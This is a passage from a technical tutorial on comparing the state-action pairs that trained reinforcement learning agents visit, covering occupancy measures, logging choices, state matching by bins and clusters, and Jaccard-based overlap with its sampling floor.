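# Comparing the state-action pairs that trained agents visit

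## What is compared, and why reward alone is not enough

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated city, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and adjusts its choices to collect more reward over time. Researchers mostly judge a trained agent by how much reward it collects. They can also log the situations an agent has been in and what it did in each, then compare two agents' logs.

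Comparing the state-action pairs that agents visit can show that two agents with the same score learned from different experience, or do the same job in different ways. Either difference may matter once conditions change. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) point out that separate training runs of one algorithm can produce agents that score similarly but behave differently, and that these agents vary in how robust they are and how they fail.

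### Two agents on a small grid

In a simple example, an agent starts in the top left square of a three-by-three board and has to reach the bottom right one. The board and its rules are the environment. A state is the agent's situation, which here is the square it stands on. The agent's actions are up, down, left and right, and a move against the edge leaves it where it was. The agent loses one point for every move, and also gains ten for the move that reaches the goal.

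An episode is one attempt from start to goal, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. The shortest routes take four moves, so the best possible return is 10 − 4 = 6. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action, or a probability for each action, in every state, including squares the agent never reaches.

States are rarely this simple. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2019) uses the video game Frogger, where a frog must cross a road and then a river. The agents' state has four entries: what lies north, south, east and west of the frog. The grid is useful because a reader can check everything by hand.

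Suppose that two agents have finished training. One goes right, right, down, down. The other goes down, down, right, right.

| Move | Right-first agent | Down-first agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | top left, right | top left, down |
| 2 | top middle, right | middle left, down |
| 3 | top right, down | bottom left, right |
| 4 | middle right, down | bottom middle, right |

Each entry in the table is a state-action pair, which is a situation together with the action the agent takes in it. An agent's visited set contains every distinct pair in its record. The two visited sets have four pairs each and none in common. Both agents visit the top left square, but they take different actions there, so the pairs differ. Both agents have a return of 6 and have learned to take a shortest path.

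Their training may have looked quite different from this. Agents usually explore while they learn by taking some actions at random. The board has eight squares from which an agent can move and four actions in each, which makes 32 possible state-action pairs. If both agents wandered at random for long enough early in training, each would have tried all 32. They would then have visited exactly the same pairs in training, but would share none in evaluation, when they run without further learning.

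### Three questions, and the record each one needs

"How different are these two agents?" is therefore too vague to have an answer. It can mean at least three things.

Finding out what experience each agent learned from requires the visits it made during training, including those from random exploration. One of Sequeira and Gervasio's Frogger agents shows why the finished agent's record is no substitute. They set its penalty for dying in the river at 10,000 points, against 200 for their other agents. In 2,000 test games this agent never died in the river, whereas their best-performing agent died there 2,395 times. It also never got past the first level, since the way to the goal leads across the water. The deaths from which it must have learned to stay out of the river are in the training record, not the test games.

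The evaluation visits show what each finished agent does. Sequeira and Gervasio note that data logged during training can include information beyond the learned policy, such as difficulties the agent met along the way, whereas data logged afterwards represent that policy better. Mixing the two kinds of record makes a comparison meaningless. When the down-first agent's training visits are compared with its own evaluation visits, 28 of the 32 pairs appear in only one record, even though both records come from the same agent.

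The visited sets alone do not show in which states the two agents would choose differently. The right-first and down-first agents could have identical policies in every square except the top left. The table is consistent with this, because after the first move neither agent enters a square that the other acts in. One differing choice would then account for four differing pairs on each side. To find where the policies differ, an analyst has to put both agents in the same states and compare the actions they choose.

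We can often find out what an agent would do even in states it has never visited, because a neural network produces an action for any input. Those actions deserve less trust. Stork, Zaefferer and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents on a maze and found that the best one chose well along its own route but would have run into walls from some positions off it.

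### Return as a weighted sum

A visited set records whether a pair occurred and ignores how often. The occupancy measure adds the frequencies. It is the share of an agent's time that falls on each state-action pair, usually with later steps counting for less. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a definition that, for a policy π, works out as

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left[\,p_0(s,a) + \gamma\,p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2\,p_2(s,a) + \cdots\right].$$

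Here p₀(s,a) is the probability that the agent starts in state s and takes action a, p₁(s,a) is the probability that it is in s and takes a one step later, and so on. A visit at step t has weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the factor 1 − γ in front makes the shares sum to one. The occupancy of a pair also equals the share of time spent in its state multiplied by the probability of taking its action there, so it reflects both where an agent goes and what it does there.

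Discounting gives more weight to the start of an episode, though sometimes only slightly more. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the example of a machine that starts in good condition, wears out and needs replacing. Under the best policy, the discounted share of time with a good machine is 69.0%, compared with 66.7% without discounting. The undiscounted measure, which *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) uses, is the long-run average share of steps spent on each pair. If the grid episode restarts whenever the agent reaches the goal, each of the right-first agent's four pairs has an undiscounted share of one quarter.

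With γ = 0.9, the same four pairs have weights of 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and 0.0729. These sum to 0.3439 because the formula describes a process that never stops. The remaining 0.6561 covers the time after the episode ends, when the agent in effect sits on the goal square and receives no reward. An analyst should leave out that remainder and rescale the four weights to sum to 1. Otherwise, two agents that share no pairs on the board would appear to behave the same way about two thirds of the time.

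The link to the score takes one line of algebra. Laidlaw and colleagues scale the discounted return by the same factor, 1 − γ. The reward at any step is the reward of whichever pair the agent is in at that step, so adding up rewards step by step gives the same total as adding them up pair by pair, with each pair weighted by how much of the agent's time it takes:

$$J(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\left[\,r_0 + \gamma\,r_1 + \gamma^2\,r_2 + \cdots\right] = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

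Here r₀ is the average reward at the first step, r₁ the average at the next, and so on, and R(s,a) is the reward of a pair. For the right-first agent, the first three pairs have a reward of −1 and the last has 9, so the sum is −0.1 − 0.09 − 0.081 + 0.6561 = 0.3851. The down-first agent visits four other pairs, but its sum has the same four terms, so you can't tell from the sum which pairs an agent visited.

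The board has six shortest routes, and each gives a return of 0.3851, as does any mixture of them. For example, an agent that tosses a coin at the start and then follows either the top edge or the left edge has an occupancy measure halfway between those of the two original agents, and the same return. More generally, *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning (2025)* describes the occupancy measures that policies can achieve in problems with finitely many states and actions. They form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions that contains every point between any two of its points. Return is a linear function on that solid, so all the occupancy measures with a given return lie on a flat slice through it. On the grid, the slice for the best return has six corners, one for each shortest route.

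Sometimes only one behaviour can produce a given score. If the board had only one shortest route, any two agents with the best score would have to follow it, so equal scores would imply equal behaviour. Even then, the score would not show what either agent had tried during training. Agents with equal but lower scores generally have more room to differ, since they can lose the same number of points in different places.

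Stork and colleagues' maze is a published case of the same thing. It has 22 positions and four routes to the goal, two of them equally good. After repeated training runs, two agents shared first rank. The researchers measured the distance between agents by adding up the differences in their chosen actions over a set of positions. The distance between the two top agents was 5 over all the positions, 2 over the positions that at least one of them had visited, and 1 over those on the reference agent's route. The agent in thirteenth place also differed from the best one by only 1 over the positions on their two routes, so a small difference in choices can greatly reduce reward. Stork and colleagues conclude that focusing on reward alone might not be the best choice. The distance also depends on which states the analyst includes.

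Agents that earn similar rewards can also differ in their training experience. In *Domain-Driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning*, Gaur, Deshkar and colleagues (2025) had several algorithms learn lockdown and vaccination policy for a simulated community of 1,000 people. In the scenario where good masks were plentiful, two of the algorithms, TD3 and DDPG, had mean training rewards of 2.853 and 2.938, but TD3 visited 28.9% of the possible states during training and DDPG visited 11.1%. Gaur and colleagues treat wider coverage as a merit, and TD3 comes first in their combined ranking. Their test runs leave room for doubt about whether wider coverage is better, since all of the action sequences they extracted for DDPG ended in the state they judged best, against about 35% for TD3.

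### Behaviour seen from outside

Comparing visited pairs is a form of interpretability, the effort to make trained systems understandable to people. It requires only a log of states and actions, not access to the neural network that produced them, so it can be used on agents with quite different internals as long as their states and actions can be matched. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) sort explanation methods for reinforcement learning by what they set out to explain: a single action, a trajectory (the sequence of states and actions in one episode), a whole policy, the agent's objective or the course of its learning. They argue that none of these targets fits behaviour in the sense of a pattern that recurs over many episodes. A log of visits can reveal such a pattern, for example that one agent keeps to the top row, but the log alone does not explain why the agent does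 so.

The idea comes from several sources. Sequeira and Gervasio used visit counts to help explain agents to people, and included a coverage statistic for how much of the observation space an agent had seen. *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki, 2020) proposed describing policies by the states they reach, partly because different policies can have the same return. The simplest comparison of explored state-action pairs comes from *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024), a study of Pac-Man and other simple games. It defined D_LG as the percentage of explored pairs that only one of two agents had tried.

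## Recording visits and deciding which ones count as the same

Before computing the percentage of state-action pairs that only one of two agents has tried, an analyst has to choose which runs to log and decide when two logged visits count as the same pair. On the three-by-three board, the choice between training and evaluation runs changed the result from 0 to 100%, and the rule for matching visits can change it just as much.

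### Training visits or evaluation visits

Answering questions about an agent's experience requires visits logged during training, as the Frogger agents showed. Training produces these visits anyway, so they are easy to log, but they come from many policies because the policy changes with each update. Keshari (2026) points out in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* that a score averaged over recent training episodes covers several versions of a policy and doesn't describe any single one. Keshari read the released code of twelve projects that use ProcGen, a set of video games with automatically generated levels, and found that six take their test scores from such running averages. Visits from the last thousand training episodes also mix several versions of the policy. To see what a finished agent does, an analyst has to stop the learning, save the policy and run that one version.

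A training run can contain both training and test episodes. Bono and colleagues trained their agents for 1,000 episodes and tested them for ten episodes after every ten of training, so a logger that recorded every move in the game would mix equal numbers of each. Marking each visit with its episode, step and purpose (training or testing) keeps the two separate. If an evaluation log contains actions to which the saved policy gives almost no probability, it probably includes training episodes. When training logs are compared, they should cover equal amounts of training, since the set of visited pairs can only grow.

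The log also needs a definition of the action, because the action an agent chooses is not always the one that takes effect. In *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), agents learn two small grid games, Taxi and Cliff Walking, while the environment replaces their chosen action with a random one with probability ε. Cliff Walking has four actions, so at ε = 0.2 a log of chosen actions would differ from a log of executed actions on 15% of steps. The replacement is part of the environment, and the agent learns from what followed its own choice. Exploration noise, however, comes from the agent. In *Neetyabhas*, a study of epidemic control by Venugopalan, Deshkar and colleagues (2026), the training algorithms add this noise and then store the noisy action. A sensible rule for both cases is to log the action the agent sends to the environment, after its own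 noise and before any change the environment makes.

### Sampled or most probable actions

If a policy gives a probability for each action, an agent being tested can either sample its actions from those probabilities or always take the most probable one, which researchers call acting greedily. Sampling uses the trained policy unchanged, while acting greedily removes one source of chance and so makes runs easier to repeat. The agent behaves nearly the same either way when one action is far more probable than the others in almost every state.

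Otherwise they can be very different agents. Keshari trained six agents on each of eight ProcGen games and tested every one both ways, on levels it had not trained on. Five of the games show the range of outcomes:

| Game | Random play | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| Coinrun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
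| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In Miner, trained networks score five times as much as random play when they sample their actions, but the same networks score only about half as much as random play when they act greedily. In Fruitbot, acting greedily scores higher than sampling in all six runs. Keshari has not isolated the cause, but suggests that a greedy agent can keep repeating a failing route that random play would eventually leave. In a visit log, this would appear as a few state-action pairs that recur until the time limit. Another warning sign is a test return far from the one the agent's developers report.

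Sampled and greedy action selection can produce similar scores but different logs of visits. *Policy-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Hyperheuristics for Job-Shop Scheduling Problems* (2026), a study of how to order jobs on machines, found that the two methods finished the work in similar times. One reason was that a well-trained agent almost always picks the same action. In one case, though, two actions had similar probabilities, and the agent alternated between them without affecting the finishing time. A sampled log would contain both actions there, but a greedy log would contain only one.

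The best rule for choosing actions is usually the one the agent will follow in use, and both agents in a comparison need the same rule. Finding out which rule a program follows may require reading its code. Of the eleven projects in Keshari's audit that test on new levels, nine don't explicitly choose a rule when evaluating and sample actions by default. The choice is simpler for agents that learn a value for each action, because the policy they learned is to take the highest-valued action.

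### The environment confound

Two agents trained in different environments had different states available to them, so their training visits will differ regardless of what each agent learned.

Suppose one agent trains on the open three-by-three board and another trains on a board where a wall seals off the top middle, top right and middle right squares. The first agent can try 32 pairs and the second only 5 × 4 = 20. If both try every pair they can, 12 of the 32 pairs, or 37.5%, still appear in only one record, solely because of the wall.

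In Bono and colleagues' experiments, one agent trains in the original game and the other in a noisy version of it. They make the noisy version by computing the probability of every transition in the game, adding random noise to those probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one. The noise allows some moves that the original game rules out, and these lead to states that no agent could otherwise reach. Part of any difference between the pairs the two agents explore therefore reflects the difference between the games. They also draw new noise before each game, so two agents trained at the same noise level may not have faced identical conditions.

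To fix this, the analyst can also run both trained agents in one common environment. The same states are then open to both, so any remaining difference comes from their policies and from chance. This measures how the agents behave after training, so it can't replace the training comparison. If the analyst can list the reachable states, as Bono and colleagues did, they can also restrict the training comparison to pairs that both environments allow. On the walled board this leaves 20 pairs, all of which both agents tried, so the difference falls to zero.

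The common environment should be chosen with care. On the walled board, an agent that had learned to go right first would push against the wall from its first move and visit a single pair until time ran out. That result shows how the agent copes with a change, but it is weak evidence of how the agent behaves in the environment where it was trained. Running both agents in each of the two environments separates these cases. Sometimes no common environment is available. Kanervisto and colleagues list the need for one as a limitation of their method, and give real-world robots as an example where this need is hard to meet.

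### Starting states, episodes and steps

The right-first agent always begins in the top left square, its policy is fixed, and the board has no randomness, so a thousand test episodes contain the same four state-action pairs as a single episode. More episodes can add new pairs only if something varies between them, and in a predictable environment that has to be the starting state.

Both agents should begin from the same list of starting states, drawn from the situations the analyst cares about. Venugopalan and colleagues, for example, start their simulated epidemics with 1%, 5% or 10% of people infected. An agent that started only at 10% would record many situations that an agent starting at 1% might never reach. Such a mismatch tends to produce differences concentrated in the first steps of each episode. Even a random draw of starting states can matter. Keshari tested trained agents and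 random play on the same three draws of levels, and reports that the seed used for the draw was one of two choices that affected a conclusion.

Agents that run for the same number of episodes often take different numbers of steps. If one agent balances a pole for 500 steps per episode and another drops it after 25, a hundred episodes yield 50,000 visits for the first and 2,500 for the second. The first agent's visited set may be larger only because its episodes last longer. Running the weaker agent for 2,000 episodes equalizes the visits but gives it twenty times as many starts. Comparing only the first 25 steps of each episode discards nearly everything the better agent does. Since none of these choices is neutral, it is safest to report results for both equal episodes and equal steps. A difference that appears under only one of them probably comes from episode length.

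Liu (2026) notes in *Auditability Is Not One Property* that, in pole-balancing tests, a policy that fails early visits more of the state space before its episode ends, so the spread of its visits depends on both where it operates and how long it lasts. If an analyst runs several copies of a game in parallel and stops after the first 128 episodes to finish, the record will contain too many short episodes, because the long ones are still running. Taking an equal number from each copy, as Keshari did, avoids this.

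### Exact matching and hashing

After logging the visits, the analyst needs a rule for when two of them count as the same. The strictest rule requires identical states and identical actions. It suits small worlds such as Bono and colleagues' Pac-Man, where a state is a grid that shows what occupies each square, though even a board with 20 open squares, one ghost and ten food pellets has up to 20 × 20 × 2¹⁰ = 409,600 states. Exact matching fails when states contain finely measured quantities, since a pole at 0.5000 degrees and one at 0.5001 would count as different. It also fails on screen images with a running clock, because almost no two frames are identical.

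Exact matching can also be too strict about actions. ProcGen offers 15 actions, but Keshari counts only 4 to 11 with distinct effects, depending on the game. In Miner, three actions move the player left. Two agents that always moved left, but used different actions to do it, would share no state-action pairs. Merging such actions makes sense when the question is about observable behaviour.

Merging actions before picking the most probable one can change which action is chosen. If three leftward actions have a probability of 0.2 each and one upward action has 0.4, a greedy agent goes up, but merging first would select left, with a total of 0.6. When Keshari merged the actions before picking the most probable group, the choice changed on 38% of steps in Miner and 73% in Heist. A log of a greedy agent should record the action the agent took, and any merging should be done afterwards.

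A hash function turns a state of any size into a short code. An ordinary hash is an efficient way to match states exactly, because identical states get identical codes and the log takes up less memory. But different states can share a code by accident. For N different states and b-bit codes, the expected number of accidental matches is about N² / 2ᵇ⁺¹. With 100,000 states, that is about one match for 32-bit codes and about 76,000 for 16-bit codes.

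Some hash functions are designed to give similar states the same code. One method draws b random directions and records one bit per direction, for whether the state vector points along it or against it. Two vectors θ degrees apart get the same code with probability (1 − θ/180)ᵇ. States 10 degrees apart share an 8-bit code 63% of the time and a 32-bit code 16% of the time, so using more bits makes the match stricter. Both agents' logs have to use the same random directions, or their codes can't be compared.

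### Bins for continuous variables

Binning divides each variable's range into intervals and treats all values within an interval as equal. In an example with a single variable that runs from 0 to 1, agent A visits 0.12, 0.31, 0.52 and 0.71, while agent B visits 0.14, 0.34, 0.58 and 0.93. Both agents take the same action every time.

| Number of equal bins | Pairs in either record | Pairs in both | Difference |
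|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 25% |
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 40% |
| 100 | 8 | 0 | 100% |

Every row uses the same visits, but they all match with two bins and none match with a hundred. Ten bins seem about right, because three of B's visits lie close to A's and the fourth lies further away. But whether a gap of 0.06 is small depends on the task. It may be trivial for a robot's position in a room, but it may decide which action is correct for the angle of a falling pole.

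The positions of the bin edges matter as well as the number of bins. With two bins split at 0.5, the values 0.01 and 0.49 match but 0.49 and 0.51 do not. An analyst can shift all the edges by half a bin and recompute to see how much the result depends on their positions.

With several variables, the number of cells is the number of bins per variable raised to the power of the number of variables. Four bins for each of the four variables in CartPole, a standard pole-balancing task, give 4⁴ = 256 cells. Four bins for each of the six variables in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, give 4⁶ = 4,096. CartPole has two actions and Acrobot three, so there are 512 and 12,288 possible pairs, respectively. Kanervisto and colleagues use ten equal bins per variable as one of their baselines and warn that the computation required explodes as variables are added. With ten bins each,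 eight variables would give 100 million cells. A log of 50,000 visits could reach at most 0.05% of them, so two logs of the same agent might hardly overlap.

### Clusters and learned embeddings

Bins are impractical for images, which have thousands of pixels. Instead, a program can reduce each image to a short list of numbers, its features, and then group similar lists into clusters. K-means, a common method, looks for a chosen number of centres that minimize the sum of squared distances from each list to its nearest centre. Two visits match if their images fall in the same cluster and the agents take the same action.

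Suppose each frame has two features. Agent A's three frames are at (1, 1), (2, 1) and (8, 1), agent B's are at (1, 2), (2, 2) and (8, 9), and both agents always take the same action. With three clusters, the four frames near the origin form one cluster and the other two frames each get their own. The agents share one of the three state-action pairs, so the difference is 67%. With two clusters, the best grouping puts (8, 1) and (8, 9) together, and the difference is zero. With six clusters, each frame has its own, and the difference is 100%.

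K-means starts from random centres and can settle on a grouping that is not the best. In the two-cluster case, it may instead put (8, 9) in one cluster and the other five frames in the other. The sum of squared distances is then 36, only slightly above the best value of 34, but the difference between the agents rises from 0 to 50%. Comparisons based on clusters therefore need several random starts as well as several numbers of clusters.

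A learned embedding replaces simple features with the output of a neural network, in which similar states ideally lie close together. Kanervisto and colleagues suggest training such an encoder for images before comparing agents. All agents must share the same encoder, because separate networks could give the same image unrelated embeddings. The comparison also depends on what the encoder learned to preserve. One trained to reproduce whole screens may leave out a ball only a few pixels wide, because the omission hardly affects its error. States that differ only in the ball's position would then count as the same, even though a player needs to know where the ball is.

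Kanervisto and colleagues' main method avoids hard boundaries altogether. They pool the states from all agents and fit a mixture of overlapping bell-shaped clusters, so that a state can belong partly to several. Then they shift each cluster's centre towards the states that a given agent visited:

$$\hat{\mu} = \alpha\,m + (1-\alpha)\,\mu, \qquad \alpha = \frac{n}{n+r}.$$

Here μ is the shared centre, m is the average of the agent's states in that cluster, n is the number of those states, counting partial members, and r is a constant the analyst sets. If r is 10 and the agent has 30 visits in the cluster, the centre moves three quarters of the way to the agent's own average. With no visits, it stays where it was. Two agents are far apart if their centres have moved to different places. A state near a cluster boundary no longer flips the result, but the method leaves out actions, so it can't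 distinguish agents that act differently in the same states.

### Descriptions chosen by hand

People who know a task can describe its states in words, as Sequeira and Gervasio do with their four-part view of what surrounds the frog. These descriptions are easy to read and keep the number of states small, but they can leave out something the agent relies on.

Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021), in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs*, found a way to detect this. They described CartPole with ten statements, such as "the pole is falling left" and "the cart is near the middle". They ran each trained agent 2,000 times and recorded which action it took most often under each description. They then built a second agent that saw only the descriptions and copied the most frequent action. It performed much worse than the original, often dropping the pole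 or running off the track.

The researchers suspected that the ten statements could not describe a pole that leans to one side but stays stable because the cart is moving, so they added two more, one for each side. Across 105 trained agents, the copies then kept the pole up for the full 200 steps in 78.16% of runs, against 78.65% for the originals. The copies still failed more often than the originals between about steps 25 and 50, so agents with similar success rates can behave differently. The test is still useful for any matching rule, because if an agent rebuilt from the cells or clusters fails where the original succeeds, the rule has probably merged states that the original treats differently.

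### One rule for every agent, at several resolutions

All agents in a comparison need the same matching rule. Suppose one agent visits only values between 0 and 1, another visits only values between 10 and 11, and we split each log at its own middle value into "low" and "high" bins. The agents then appear identical because both visit "low" and "high", although they have no values in common. In practice the distortion is usually smaller and harder to spot. When Liu fitted bins separately for each training run, the bin edges differed by up to 0.157 units, so the same label could refer to different states.

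The rule can come from a separate set of runs or from the agents' own logs. Liu set the bin edges from random play and froze them before comparing anything, so new agents can be added later without changing old results. But random play may never reach the situations where skilled agents spend their time, and those situations can all end up in one outer bin. Pooling every agent's visits covers all the places they went. In the cluster example, two centres fitted to agent A's frames alone would group B's frame at (8, 9) with A's at (8, 1) and hide the only large difference. But with pooling, the clusters change whenever another agent is added, and the analyst has to recompute every earlier comparison.

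The analyst should fix the binning rule before looking at the differences, because a free choice of bins allows almost any answer. Repeating the calculation at several resolutions then shows how much the conclusion depends on the bins. The percentages will change, so the analyst should check whether the same agents remain the most alike. The bins are too fine if two logs of one agent share almost nothing, and too coarse if a trained agent and a random one look the same. Liu did not try other bin counts and says the four-bin grid may have influenced every result that uses it.

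### How epidemic-control studies set their bins

Published coverage figures depend heavily on these choices. In Gaur and colleagues' simulated community, a state consists of the shares of people with mild infections, people in hospital and households short of supplies. Each share has five bins, with edges at 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 100%. The researchers chose narrow bins at the low end because they expected few situations above 20%. As a result, mild infection shares of 21% and 95% count as the same.

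Dividing each of three quantities into five bins gives 125 cells. Gaur and colleagues count only 45 as possible. Their reason is that at most 10% of people can be in hospital, though that limit alone would leave 50. The choice of total changes the coverage figures a lot. TD3's 28.9% coverage is 13 of the 45 cells, and DDPG's 11.1% is 5. Out of 125, the same visits would give 10.4% and 4%. Each of the 45 cells adds 2.2 percentage points, so small gaps between algorithms mean little.

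Actions add far more possibilities. A policy in this simulation has eight parts, which are a start day and a duration for lockdown and the same two settings for vaccination in each of three age groups. With three bins for each part, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 actions and 45 × 6,561 = 295,245 state-action pairs. A 100-day simulation with weekly decisions includes at most 15 pairs. Even 750 exploration episodes, as Venugopalan and colleagues used in a closely related study, would cover at most 11,250 pairs, or less than 4%. Yet Gaur and colleagues report "unified coverage" of 68.7% for TD3. This measure combines state and state-action coverage, but they give no formula. It can't be a plain average, because state-action coverage would then have to be 108.6%. The state-action part probably uses a much smaller reference set, and readers can't interpret the 68.7% without knowing which one.

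Venugopalan and colleagues, a team with the same members, describe states by the same three quantities but report them in thirds. If the hospital limit holds there too, every state falls in the lowest third for that quantity, so it can't distinguish between states. Neither grid is a finer version of the other. Communities with 2% and 30% of households short of supplies fall in the same third but in different bins of the five-bin grid, while those with 25% and 70% fall in different thirds but in the same bin.

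The two studies also rank the algorithms differently. In Venugopalan and colleagues' results, a version of TD3 that allows for uncertainty in both states and actions is one of the two algorithms with the widest state coverage. In Gaur and colleagues' results, the same version ties for the narrowest when good masks are plentiful and comes sixth of eight when they are scarce. The bins may not be the cause, because the studies cover different sets of scenarios. Computing coverage from the same logs with both grids would show whether the bins change the ranking.

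## Computing the overlap of two visited sets, and what chance alone produces

After applying the same matching rule to both agents' logs, an analyst has a set of distinct state-action pairs for each agent and can count how many pairs the sets share. This count depends heavily on how much data the logs contain. If the logs are short, two records of one unchanged policy can appear to have almost nothing in common. Even agents that learned opposite habits can appear identical if both explored for long enough.

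### The three-way split

Every pair in the combined record belongs to one of three groups: pairs that both agents visited, pairs that only the first visited and pairs that only the second visited. Bono and colleagues express each group as a percentage, and the three percentages add up to 100. The set difference is the sum of the two one-sided shares. If A and B are the visited sets and |A| is the number of pairs in A, then

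$$D = 100\,\frac{|A\setminus B| + |B\setminus A|}{|A\cup B|} = 100\left(1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}\right) = 100\,(1-J).$$

Here A∖B contains the pairs only the first agent visited, A∩B the pairs both visited, and A∪B the pairs at least one visited. The second step works because any pair in A∪B that is not in A∩B was visited by only one agent. J is the Jaccard similarity, which Gotelli and Chao (2013), in *Measuring and Estimating Species Richness, Species Diversity, and Biotic Similarity*, list among the familiar measures of similarity between two samples of species.

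The denominator counts only pairs that at least one agent visited. On the three-by-three board, the right-first and down-first agents visit four pairs each and share none, so the set difference is 8 out of 8, or 100%. Dividing by all 32 possible pairs would give 25%, because the 24 pairs that neither agent tried would count as agreement. Adding squares that no agent can reach would lower the 25% further, even though the agents' behavior stayed the same.

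Liu avoids using the full grid as the denominator for this reason. For each of eight CartPole agents, Liu listed the cells in which the agent clearly favoured one action. Together the lists covered 193 of the 256 cells, and a single list covered on average 59.7% of those 193, or 45% of the full grid. On Acrobot the lists together covered 608 of 4,096 cells, and a single list covered on average 34.8% of those 608, or about 5% of the full grid. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Schweighofer, Radler and colleagues, 2022) also uses a smaller denominator. It measures the coverage of one dataset by dividing its number of distinct pairs by the number in a reference dataset of the same size.

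Dividing by the combined record also means that the denominator changes with every pair of agents, so a 40% difference may be 40 state-action pairs in one comparison and 40,000 in another. Reporting the three raw counts next to the percentages solves this problem.

Long logs can contain more distinct pairs than a computer can conveniently store. Schweighofer and colleagues count them with HyperLogLog, a method that estimates the number of distinct items from a small summary of the data. An analyst can merge the summaries of two logs to estimate the size of the combined set, then calculate the overlap as |A∩B| = |A| + |B| − |A∪B|. This can be inaccurate when the overlap is small. If each log has 100,000 pairs and the combined set has 190,000, the overlap is 10,000. Overestimating the combined set by 2% would reduce the apparent overlap to 6,200.

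### What the one-sided shares add

The set difference alone doesn't distinguish between two agents that each have some pairs of their own and two agents where one's set lies entirely inside the other's. The one-sided shares do. The open-board agent tried 32 pairs and the walled-board agent tried 20. Of the pairs tried by either agent, 62.5% were tried by both, 37.5% by the open-board agent only and 0% by the walled-board agent only. If each agent had instead been the only one to try 18.75% of the pairs, the set difference would be the same, but each would have had experience that the other lacked.

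The containment of A in B, |A∩B| / |A|, is the share of the first agent's pairs that the second also visited. The other agent visited 100% of the walled-board agent's pairs, while the walled-board agent visited 62.5% of the other's. Reporting both directions is especially useful when the sets differ in size, because the Jaccard similarity can't exceed the smaller set's size divided by the larger's. Liu's lists for Acrobot have between 77 and 303 entries. Even if the longest list contained every entry in the shortest, their Jaccard similarity would be 77/303, or about 0.25, and their set difference about 75%.

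### Drawing the split as a grid

An exploration grid shows where two visited sets differ. Bono and colleagues put states along the horizontal axis and actions in rows, so each cell is one state-action pair. They use pink for pairs that only one agent visited. In the version below, R marks a pair that only the right-first agent visited, and D marks a pair that only the down-first agent visited.

| | top left | top middle | top right | middle left | centre | middle right | bottom left | bottom middle |
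|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| down | D | · | R | D | · | R | · | · |
| left | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| right | R | R | · | · | · | · | D | D |

A column with both letters, as in the top left, marks a square where the agents chose different actions. In this grid, a column with only one of the letters marks a square where only that agent acted. The percentages alone don't show whether the agents chose different actions in the same square or acted in different squares.

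The order of the columns determines which patterns a reader can see. For example, sorting Pac-Man states by the number of food pellets left would show whether two agents diverge early or late in the game. A plot of a game with hundreds of thousands of states has far more columns than a screen has pixels across, so each column of pixels has to show the average of many states.

### An example with six pairs

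Suppose two agents each take 1,000 steps and visit six state-action pairs between them.

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A's visits | 500 | 300 | 190 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent B's visits | 500 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 190 | 10 |

Both agents visited pairs 1 and 2, only A visited 3 and 4, and only B visited 5 and 6. They share two of the six pairs, so the Jaccard similarity is 0.333 and the set difference is 66.7%. Yet each agent spends 80% of its steps (800 of 1,000) on pairs 1 and 2, split between the two pairs in the same proportions.

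The rare pairs also make the result unstable, so it can vary between logs even when the agents stay the same. Agent A spends 1% of its time on pair 4, so if steps were independent, a log of 50 steps would not include that pair with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The same probability applies to pair 6 in a log of agent B. If both logs lack their rare pair, they share two pairs out of four and the difference falls to 50%. If only one does, the difference is 60%.

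### The difference that chance alone produces

Missing data made the agents look more alike in the six-pair example, but it more often makes agents look different, because two logs of the same behaviour are missing different pairs.

Consider a policy that visits K state-action pairs equally often, and a log of N independent visits. One visit misses a given pair with probability 1 − 1/K, so all N visits miss it with probability (1 − 1/K)ᴺ, which is close to exp(−N/K) when K is large. The log therefore contains a share of the K pairs of about

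$$q = 1-e^{-N/K}.$$

Now run the same policy again and log another N visits. A given pair appears in both logs with probability q² and in at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q². The Jaccard similarity of the two runs is then roughly

$$J \approx \frac{q^2}{2q-q^2} = \frac{q}{2-q}.$$

With K = 10,000 and N = 1,000, q is 0.095 and J is 0.05, so two runs of one policy appear to differ by 95%. The apparent difference is still 54% at N = 10,000 and falls to 1.3% at N = 50,000. This apparent difference is the sampling floor, the difference to expect when both logs come from the same policy. A floor of 5% requires an average of about 3.7 visits per pair in each log, and a floor of 1% requires about 5.3.

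Comparing logs of unequal length is misleading. If one run of the policy has 50,000 visits and another run of the same policy has 10,000, the set difference is about 37%. Pairs found only in the longer log account for 36.6 points, and pairs found only in the shorter log account for 0.4. An analyst could easily conclude that one agent had explored everything the other had and much more.

### Rare pairs and dependent steps

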